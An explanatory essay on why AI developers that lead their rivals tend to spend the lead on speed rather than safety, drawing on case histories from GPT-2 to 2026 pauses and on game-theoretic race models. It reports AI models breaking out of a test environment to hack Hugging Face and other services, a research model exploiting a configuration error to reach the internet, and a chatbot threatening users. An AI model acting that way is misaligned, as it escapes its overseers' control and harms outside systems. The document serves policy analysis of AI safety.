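# Why AI developers with a lead tend to choose speed over caution

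## What is a lead, and how can a developer spend it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies compete to build the most capable general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and programming assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known developers in the West, and several Chinese companies follow some months behind. Each one trains a model, sells access to it, and puts the revenue and its investors' money into training a stronger one. Executives at these companies also warn that the technology is dangerous. A capable model could help someone attack computer networks or build a biological weapon, and a more capable one might escape its developer's control.

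Guarding against those dangers takes time. Developers have to test what a model can do, protect it from theft, and work on its alignment, which means getting it to act as its developer and users intend. A developer that is ahead of its rivals has some time to spare for this work, but leaders have more often kept up their pace. How to change that depends on why they hurry. Better information about rivals would help a leader that hurries because it misjudges them, but not one that hurries because its investors expect growth.

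### Measuring a lead

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, usually given in months. Suppose one company's model reaches a certain score on a broad set of tests in January, and the nearest rival's model reaches it in May. The leader was four months ahead in January, but nobody could have known that at the time. A company deciding how to use its lead therefore has to estimate it by forecasting its rivals' progress.

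The forecast also depends on which models one counts. A public lead compares the models that companies have released, while an internal lead compares their best models, released or not. The two can differ a great deal. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than anything they sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that outsiders have little insight into such systems. This applies to rival developers as much as to journalists.

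*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models, which the public cannot get, from internally deployed ones, which a company trusts with privileged tasks and may also sell. An unreleased model speeds up its developer only if the developer uses it, for example to write research code, and that use can lengthen the lead. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release.

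A commercial lead is an advantage in users, customers or revenue, and a developer can have one without any advantage in capability. In late November 2026, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave the two companies the same model score, 174, but put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion.

The size of a lead also depends on whom the leader counts as a rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that worries only about China therefore has more time to spend than one that also wants to beat other American developers. Policy writers often use "lead" to mean the national one. Anthropic, for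 example, has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Months are an imperfect measure of a lead. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that as progress speeds up, the same gap in calendar time covers a larger gap in capability. If the whole field doubles its speed and the leader stays four months ahead, its lead in capability doubles, and each month of lead it gives up represents twice as much capability as before.

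### Three uses for four months

Suppose a developer has just finished a model and run its usual checks, and is four months ahead of its nearest rival. It can release the model now and have the best product on the market for about four months. It can spend three months on further testing and security and still release the model a month before the rival. Or it can use the four months to train the next model, so that it has a newer one by the time the rival matches this one.

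A developer spends its lead on caution if it waits the three months, accepting a smaller lead in exchange for more testing, security or alignment work before its next step. It spends the lead on speed if it releases at once or moves straight to the next model, using its advantage to release, train or grow sooner without adding time for safety. A large company can do some of each, because the people who test a model are mostly not the ones who design its successor.

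How much the three-month delay reduces the company's lead depends on what the company pauses. If it stops improving its capabilities, its lead shrinks from four months to one. If it delays only the release and continues its research, its internal lead is still four months, but it gives up three months of sales. Delaying only the release may be sincere caution about what customers could do with the model, but it barely slows the race between developers.

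The calculation also assumes that the leader knows how far behind its rival is. A developer that delays release by three months to be careful would finish a month after a rival that was two months behind, but would keep a five-month lead over one that was eight months behind. The choice therefore depends on how sure the leader is of its estimate and how bad it thinks second place would be. Releasing early can also put the lead at risk. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that knowledge about AI leaks so readily that a leader's advance often speeds up its competitors, who can copy its methods or train their own models on the outputs of its released model.

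Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a rule for this situation. The policy is a safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on which safeguards its models need at each level of capability. The rule, in an appendix, applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This commits it to spending most of the four months if necessary. But the promise is weaker than it looks, because clear evidence will be hard to get while rivals hide their best models, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is still significant. Williams and Freund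 explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an earlier version of the policy committed the company to pause whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

### What caution consists of, and what it costs

The mildest way to spend a lead on caution is to test models for longer. A developer can test a model during training, before release and after it, and safety frameworks usually specify when to test, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Extra weeks of testing before a release reduce sales and take up staff time, but they need not delay the next model.

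A developer can also delay the release itself, or stagger it so that people who defend computer systems get the model before attackers do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, finds that the frequency of attacks in its simulation falls from 0.34 to 0.26 when defenders have the new model and attackers are one generation behind. But the developer loses revenue, and perhaps customers.

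A model that is held back can still harm the company's own operations. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Holding a model back may even help the company move faster. Patel says a public release takes a lot of tedious work, including filters against misuse, user interfaces, legal review, arrangements with cloud providers, and extra training for tasks such as making slides. None of that helps a company build its next model. A leader that skips the release can put the same people on research, so outsiders cannot tell from the lack of a release whether the company is being careful or hurrying.

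Delaying training is harder to mistake for speed, and it uses up more of the lead. Each month that a developer holds off its next model shortens its internal lead by a month, unless it makes progress in some other way meanwhile. Its expensive computers also need other work or stand idle. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. For the developer in the example, six weeks would be about a third of the lead. A developer can give up less of its lead by training on schedule but limiting what the new model may do at first. Lotz also reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

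Finally, a developer can move researchers and computing power from capabilities to safety. This doesn't delay a scheduled release, so outsiders don't notice and the company gets little credit, but its progress slows by however much those people and machines would have contributed. Security work is a partial exception. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can erase a lead overnight, so a leader has a selfish reason to pay for security.

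All of this is worth doing only if developers can use the time well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls seeing little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how a dangerous one would behave. He thinks they can learn more from current models, and he now favors pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A longer lead allows more ambitious safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety strategies by the time available. With ten years, which would require strong international cooperation, developers could do extensive safety research and advance slowly under control. A leading company that has only its own lead of two to nine months can aim for a quick and possibly "janky" handover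 of safety work to AI systems. A four-month lead falls within that range.

### Six explanations

Why, then, might a developer with four months in hand decline to spend three of them on caution? Six answers recur in the debate:

- Leaders overestimate their rivals and believe they have less time than they do.
- Leads are too short, or too easily lost, for a company to risk spending them.
- Investors, and the need for revenue to pay for computing power, push companies to release and grow.
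- Users go to whoever has the best model this month, so a rival's launch sets the release date.
- People inside the companies gain money, status or satisfaction from moving fast.
- Leaders believe that staying ahead is itself the safer course, because a less careful developer would otherwise take their place.

Several of these pressures can act on one company at once, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single decision which ones were responsible. A leader that rushes out a model a week after a rival's launch may fear losing users or disappointing investors, or may wrongly think a rival is about to overtake it. Cases in which one pressure changes while the others stay the same are more useful for telling them apart.

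### Evidence about motives

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to discount. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives increasingly describe a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. That may be true, but blaming rivals also excuses the executives. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "convenient alibi" for laboratories that neglect safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, argues in remarks that appear in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* that the companies stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they now say leaves them no choice. Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests or when others can check them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points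 given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He is speaking in his own favor, so a reader needs dates and amounts to judge the claim.

Employees see more than the public does, and some of those who spoke to Mills fear that executives will choose profits over safety. But these sources are anonymous, their fear is about what other people will decide, and staff who are content with the pace have less reason to call a reporter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said under his own name that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as Axios reported. He gave up his job over this, which makes his sincerity easy to believe, but it doesn't show that he knew his employers' reasons. Internal emails and board papers are better evidence of those reasons, especially when the writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. However, these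 documents tend to become public through lawsuits, in which the lawyers on each side choose the ones that help their client.

What developers do when conditions change is better evidence than what they say. OpenAI paused its model training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a visible danger can outweigh the pressure of rivals, at least for a while. But the breach changed both what OpenAI knew about its models and how closely the press and the authorities were watching. Actions can also be misread. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic's training delay was a natural gap between two training runs, presented as something nobler. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group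 says* (2026) contrasted the company's doubled pace with Amodei's appeals to slow down. An executive who sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, but thought it useless to slow down alone, would behave the same way, even though it looks like hypocrisy.

Race models are mathematical models in which competitors choose how to divide effort between speed and safety. They show what would follow if a leader had certain aims and beliefs, but not whether real leaders have them. Their results also depend on their inputs. *The Oracle's Gambit*, which models release decisions, used estimates from a panel of language models as its inputs, so its figures for attacks are only as reliable as those estimates.

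Real companies don't get their leads at random, which complicates all the evidence from them. In an experiment, a researcher can assign leads at random and observe whether players with a larger lead take fewer risks. But the players have only a few dollars at stake for about an hour, and they have no shareholders to answer to.

Other industries offer examples of companies with a lead that risked money and lives, and the records show how their decisions turned out. The comparison is loose wherever a regulator set the minimum amount of testing, because a company there could not have skipped it. The record is also uneven, because investigators reconstruct the decision almost day by day after a rushed product kills people, while hardly anyone writes the history of a company that waited six months and had nothing go wrong.

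## Have developers in the lead really put speed first?

OpenAI had the longest public lead of recent years. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival sold a model that clearly matched it until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. That lead of about a year gave OpenAI an unusually good chance to be careful.

### OpenAI's year in front

OpenAI was already ahead commercially at the start of 2023. It had released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, to the public on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, then a board member, later said the directors had learned of the launch from Twitter. The company started selling a subscription in February 2023, gave outside programmers access on March 1 and released GPT-4 on March 14. Nine days later it announced plugins, initially for a small group of users, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. In November it announced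 a cheaper, faster version of GPT-4 and a way for customers to build and share their own chatbots.

OpenAI put speed first while it was ahead. There is no public sign that it used its lead to give any of these products extra testing.

OpenAI's record on training is harder to interpret. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, and GPT-5 came out only in August 2025. This is weak evidence of restraint, because Altman was correcting an open letter that had called for a six-month pause, not making a promise to its signatories. A company may also delay a much larger model because it does not yet have the chips and data to train it.

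By the spring of 2024, OpenAI had lost its lead and was in more of a hurry. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o, a new version of its main model, into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

### From months of testing to days

Developers often invite outside specialists to check a model for dangerous abilities before release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave these specialists and its own staff for testing from several months to a few days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, the model OpenAI was then preparing. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing.

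Most of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supported part of the account under its own name. It said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, after getting access about three weeks before the release. OpenAI said in its defense that automated tests had made the work faster. That defense has some merit, since a program can run thousands of test questions overnight. Companies had also begun to release models more often, so there was less new in each one. But neither change helps testers find an ability that a skilled person discovers only after weeks of trying.

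These reports are weaker evidence about leading developers than they seem. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months, when no rival had released a comparable model. By the time it tested o3 for days, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek were all close to OpenAI. It may have shortened its testing because it was losing its lead, which is roughly what simple theory predicts.

### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

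That excuse doesn't apply to a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, midway through its year in the lead. The company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to give the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power ("compute") it had secured by that date.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 total would be 10% of the total in 2024, 5% in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026.

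Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept even this promise. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work said that it had never received the 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

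Of all the evidence of haste, OpenAI's refusal to give its alignment researchers the chips it had promised is the hardest to blame on a rival. A competitor's launch can force a company to release a product a week early, but no single launch forces it to withhold chips from those researchers for ten months. OpenAI could have kept its promise without postponing any product, though its research would have been somewhat slower and its customers would have had fewer machines.

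### Models that companies held back, 2019 to 2023

Leaders have also waited, and OpenAI was the first to do so. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but it published only a version less than a tenth of the full size because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August while watching for misuse, and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had published a copy made with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so waiting cost it little.

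Google gave up much more. It announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021, and two of the engineers who worked on it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives turned them down, saying at least once that the program didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left to start a chatbot company. ChatGPT came out 18 months after Google announced LaMDA, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months after that.

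Google probably held LaMDA back for commercial reasons as well as for safety. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told employees in December 2022 that Google risked more damage to its reputation than a small start-up did. A chatbot that invented facts could have hurt the search business, which earned most of the company's money. Google stopped waiting once ChatGPT threatened that business.

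Anthropic's case is better evidence of a sacrifice, because the company had no older business to protect. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic explained in a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety that it hadn't wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was starting to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, it might have had the first hugely popular chatbot. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, which Anthropic could not have foreseen, so Anthropic's internal lead was much shorter than its public one, if it had an internal lead at all.

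OpenAI then kept GPT-4 back for about seven months. It used the time to train the model to refuse harmful requests and had more than 50 outside experts try to make it misbehave. This is the longest known period of testing for a model that went on to lead the field. But during those months OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model, and its partner Microsoft put GPT-4 into the Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before the official release. Microsoft soon had to limit the length of conversations because the chatbot was insulting and threatening people.

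In all four cases the developer delayed only a release and carried on with its research. Google and Anthropic also stopped waiting within four months of ChatGPT's launch, so any caution they had shown about chatbots ended once a competitor succeeded.

### Claude Mythos and the argument over Anthropic's record

The next prominent case came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but did not put it on general sale. The model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected companies and organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic lost sales but could still use the model internally.

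Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among Anthropic's sacrifices. In October 2026 he answered Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine reasons he doubted the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a team to design Anthropic's own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the decision to drop an earlier commitment to pause. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and predated his call for pacing, and that the company needed the flexibility.

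Only part of Amodei's own list concerns what Anthropic did with its lead. Besides the Mythos delay, he mentioned strict filters against biological weapons, support for a California safety law, support for limits on chip exports, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic lost customers because of the filters and loses revenue because of the refusal. Supporting export limits, however, helps Anthropic stay ahead, because they slow down Chinese developers. The "ordinary business" of buying computing power and automating research is what a company does when it uses its lead to go faster. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's choices came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

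### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the known sacrifices of speed for caution were nearly all delayed releases. That changed after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. In the announcement, OpenAI described a model with such capabilities as one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It added that Astra had played no part in the break-in. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

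This decision followed a written rule. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated "high" needs safeguards only before release. A model rated "critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's leaders can still reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, but in August they slowed down when the rule required it, while rivals were close.

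Headlines said that OpenAI had paused its training, but its own account is more specific. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company described several separate stops:

- Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume.
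- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models that it meant to release. This is a later stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.
- It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold after the two weeks were over.
- It left a significant number of jobs involving Astra paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first.

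Pretraining is not on the list, and smaller training runs continued, so the slowdown was only partial. Still, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also began to monitor far more of what its models do inside the company, which it estimated takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Unlike a two-week pause, this monitoring slows work every day because it continually uses computing power.

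Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades after the first incident had proved insufficient. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1, according to its November account of how it manages frontier risk.

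The second pause may be a sign of haste, since OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning before its systems were secure. Or the company may have made an honest mistake about a new kind of problem and then stopped within days of finding it. Both pauses were short and followed incidents that would have embarrassed any company. By November OpenAI was selling an updated version of Astra.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Fortune (2026) in early September that such slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify across all the leading companies, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

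### Anthropic's six weeks

Press reports differ on what Anthropic stopped in November 2026. Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that it had paused development of its next frontier model, while Eadicicco (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. The passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym quotes is about pretraining, which Anthropic put off from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Lotz lists paused launches among Anthropic's measures, so the company seems to have held back releases as well.

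Amodei wrote that Anthropic had acted "proactively" and had no credible concern that an incident had occurred. This makes the delay the first known case in which a developer in the lead put off pretraining without being prompted by an accident or an alarming test result. Amodei also said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

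The company also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, Deutscher reports, and to replace software from outside suppliers with its own code so that its weights are harder to steal. The engineers could otherwise have worked on products or new capabilities, so the company gives up some of that work even after the six weeks are over.

Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research is more modest. Amodei calls it experimental, and a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If Anthropic produced such a model every four months, its capability researchers would have to use the previous model about an eighth of the time, but they could keep working. The wait could matter more later, if each new model speeds up research by much more than the one before it.

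Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, and it is compared with a lead of a few months. It seems smaller compared with the increase in Anthropic's own pace of improvement, which METR estimates had about doubled in a year on well-specified tasks. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and worked at the doubled pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still get about 1.8 times as far as in a full year at the old pace.

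The lead may also shrink by less than the length of the delay, because OpenAI, the nearest rival, had lost time as well. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. OpenAI's two pauses total about 25 days, not counting the large run that it kept on hold for longer. A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher. Investors did not react badly either, and Anthropic's shares rose that day.

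The table lists the cautious cases in order. The sizes of the leads are rough estimates, most of them based on what rivals released later.

| Case | Size of the lead | Trigger | What the developer gave up | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2, February to November 2019 | About six months, judging by the first full-size copy | Fear of fake news and spam | Early publication, but no sales | Two graduates published a copy in August |
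| Google holds back LaMDA, 2021 to 2022 | Unclear; ChatGPT came 18 months after the announcement | Safety and fairness standards, and its reputation | The chance to launch the first popular chatbot | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Several months in public, perhaps none internally | Wish not to speed up the field | The same chance | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023 | About a year, counted from release | Planned safety work | Up to seven months of sales | Anthropic launched Claude the same day, and Google opened Bard a week later |
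| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos, from April 2026 | Perhaps four months, judging by OpenAI's warning about Astra | Skill at exploiting software flaws | General sales | OpenAI slowed Astra over similar fears |
| OpenAI slows Astra and pauses reinforcement learning, August 2026 | A few months at most | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and longer for the largest run | Amodei called for pacing in September |
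| OpenAI pauses again, September 20 to October 1, 2026 | A few months at most | A research model reached the internet | Eleven days of work on its most capable models | Anthropic put off its own pretraining |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 to January 2027 | A few months over American rivals, 6 to 12 over Chinese ones | No incident; a higher standard for the next model | At least six weeks of pretraining | OpenAI said it had taken a similar step |

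### How strong is the tendency?

From the launch of ChatGPT until the summer of 2026, developers in the lead usually released and trained as fast as they could. Most exceptions were delays to a release. Developers held back development itself so rarely that Li (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, called the Astra slowdown one of the first times that a developer had done so publicly over security.

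The word "publicly" matters because a company can delay a training run without telling anyone. Outsiders did not learn that Anthropic had held back Claude until the delay was over. There may have been other undisclosed delays, which would make leaders look hastier than they were. But companies that want a reputation for safety have good reason to mention their sacrifices, and the list Amodei wrote in October 2026 to defend his company's record included no delays to training.

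The tendency has weakened since August 2026, when OpenAI first gave up training time. Rivals began responding differently at about the same time. In 2022 OpenAI took the market that Google and Anthropic had left open, but in November 2026 it announced that it was slowing down too. However, the record is short, the pauses so far have lasted weeks, and two of the three followed a security failure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still describes Anthropic as racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthropic's next decision is due in January, when it must say whether its security and alignment work has gone well enough to start pretraining.

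## Would a self-interested leader slow down?

A company that cares only about itself might still slow down when it is ahead, because a disaster would ruin it along with everyone else. Past releases and pauses show what leaders did, but not whether it served their interests. Race models help to work out when slowing down would do so. Researchers solve these models for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no competitor would want to change on its own.

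### A leader that only wants to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

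Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader has 0.8 and its only rival 0.6. The lead, Δ, is 0.2, measured here in capability instead of months. The leader wants its safety level, s, to be as high as possible, because s is the probability that its project succeeds once it has won. But if it is too careful, the rival can overtake it by setting its own safety below s − 0.2, which gives the rival at best an s − 0.2 chance of success. If the rival holds back instead, the leader wins and the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e). The rival therefore holds back as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − 0.2, or s ≤ 0.2/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level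 that meets this condition, so s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

At full enmity (e = 1), the leader uses its whole lead for safety, choosing a safety level of 0.2. This lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.6, which the rival could match only by taking no precautions at all. At e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, twice its lead. The rival could still overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would then succeed only about 20% of the time. Letting the leader win is worth just as much to the rival, because 0.4 × 0.5 is also 0.2.

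So in this model, a lead does make the leader more cautious. But at full enmity the leader still causes a disaster 80% of the time, and an outsider who saw only the result would call it reckless. Some of the recorded haste, such as OpenAI's short tests of o3, may be of this kind. OpenAI's year-long lead after GPT-4 fits the model badly, because a leader that far ahead should have been very cautious.

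The leader only has to stay ahead of the second-placed team, so extra teams matter because they tend to shorten the lead. If each team draws its capability at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the overall chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

### How secrecy changes the leader's choice

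If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams. For two teams at full enmity (e = 1), this is half of x. A leader with a capability of 0.8 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, twice what it chose when it knew its rival's capability.

For example, suppose the rival's capability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the rival follows the same formula. With a safety level of 0.3, the leader is certain to win. With 0.4 it wins 80% of the time, and with 0.5 it wins 60% of the time. Multiplying each chance of winning by the safety level, which is the chance that the project then succeeds, gives 0.30, 0.32 and 0.30, so 0.4 is the best choice.

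The table gives the leader's safety level, with its chance of causing a disaster in brackets.

| What the teams know | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's capability | 0.20 (80%) | 0.40 (60%) |
| Only their own | 0.40 (60%) | 0.53 (47%) |

The leader in this example chooses more safety when it doesn't know its rival's capability because the rival happens to be close. If the rival had a capability of only 0.2, a leader that knew this would choose a safety level of 0.6, while one that didn't would stay at 0.4. Learning that a rival is weaker than expected makes a leader more careful, and learning that it is stronger makes the leader less careful.

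Armstrong and colleagues find that, averaged over all possible gaps between teams, danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or anyone else's capability. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities of up to 2, the chance of disaster is zero when teams know neither capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. All these teams judge the odds correctly, unlike a company that wrongly believes its rival is close.

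The model leaves out two things that matter to a real company. Teams can't respond to what a rival does, because each team chooses only once. They also gain nothing from winning by a wide margin, so they have no use for a lead except safety.

### A leader that profits from moving further ahead

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add both in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, slower than racing. There is no danger as long as the most advanced model stays within what safety research can handle. Once it exceeds that limit, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk can grow as the model gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

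The firms care about a disaster only because they would lose profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to other people would find it easier to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh then work out the leader's best plan when its rival will race until it catches up and may slow down after that. The leader races to a chosen distance past the safety line, then pauses until either safety research or the rival catches up. That distance may be zero, in which case the leader slows down at once, or it may be best never to stop. A leader that is far past the line keeps racing, because the pause would be long and its existing models would remain dangerous throughout. Neglecting safety early therefore makes a later pause less attractive.

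Whether two self-interested firms race or pace depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters occur. Fudenberg and Koh combine the changing risk along the racing path into one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that firms get when both race instead of keeping to the speed of safety research. The upper one is the extra growth that a firm gets from racing when its rival's path stays the same. This second gain is larger, because the firm's profit doesn't suffer from any extra progress by its rival. In one of their examples the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0:

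| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race, and cannot keep up a joint slow pace |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Either both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1.0 | They can pace, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle range. The leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the safety line, and its rival's is 0.10. If the leader expects the rival to race forever, racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, in units of its present profit, while slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396. The leader therefore races, for a gain of about 1.5%. But if it expects the rival to slow down too after catching up, the same formulas give the slowdown a value of about 0.370, or 7% more than racing. The danger, the profits and the lead are the same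 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the leader expects its rival to do.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the safety line gains from slowing down briefly even if its rival never will, because temporarily avoiding some risk outweighs losing part of its lead. Pacing is also more attractive when safety research is faster and firms are more patient.

Fudenberg and Koh's model fits OpenAI's year in the lead better than the 2013 model does. In 2023, a leader could reasonably think its models were too weak to cause a disaster that would end its profits, which would put it in the model's lowest range. By November 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the danger was harder to dismiss, and OpenAI announced a similar step after Anthropic's delay. Fudenberg and Koh finished their paper in September, so they could not have fitted the model to these events. But a single case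 is weak evidence, and the companies were also under much closer public scrutiny by then.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

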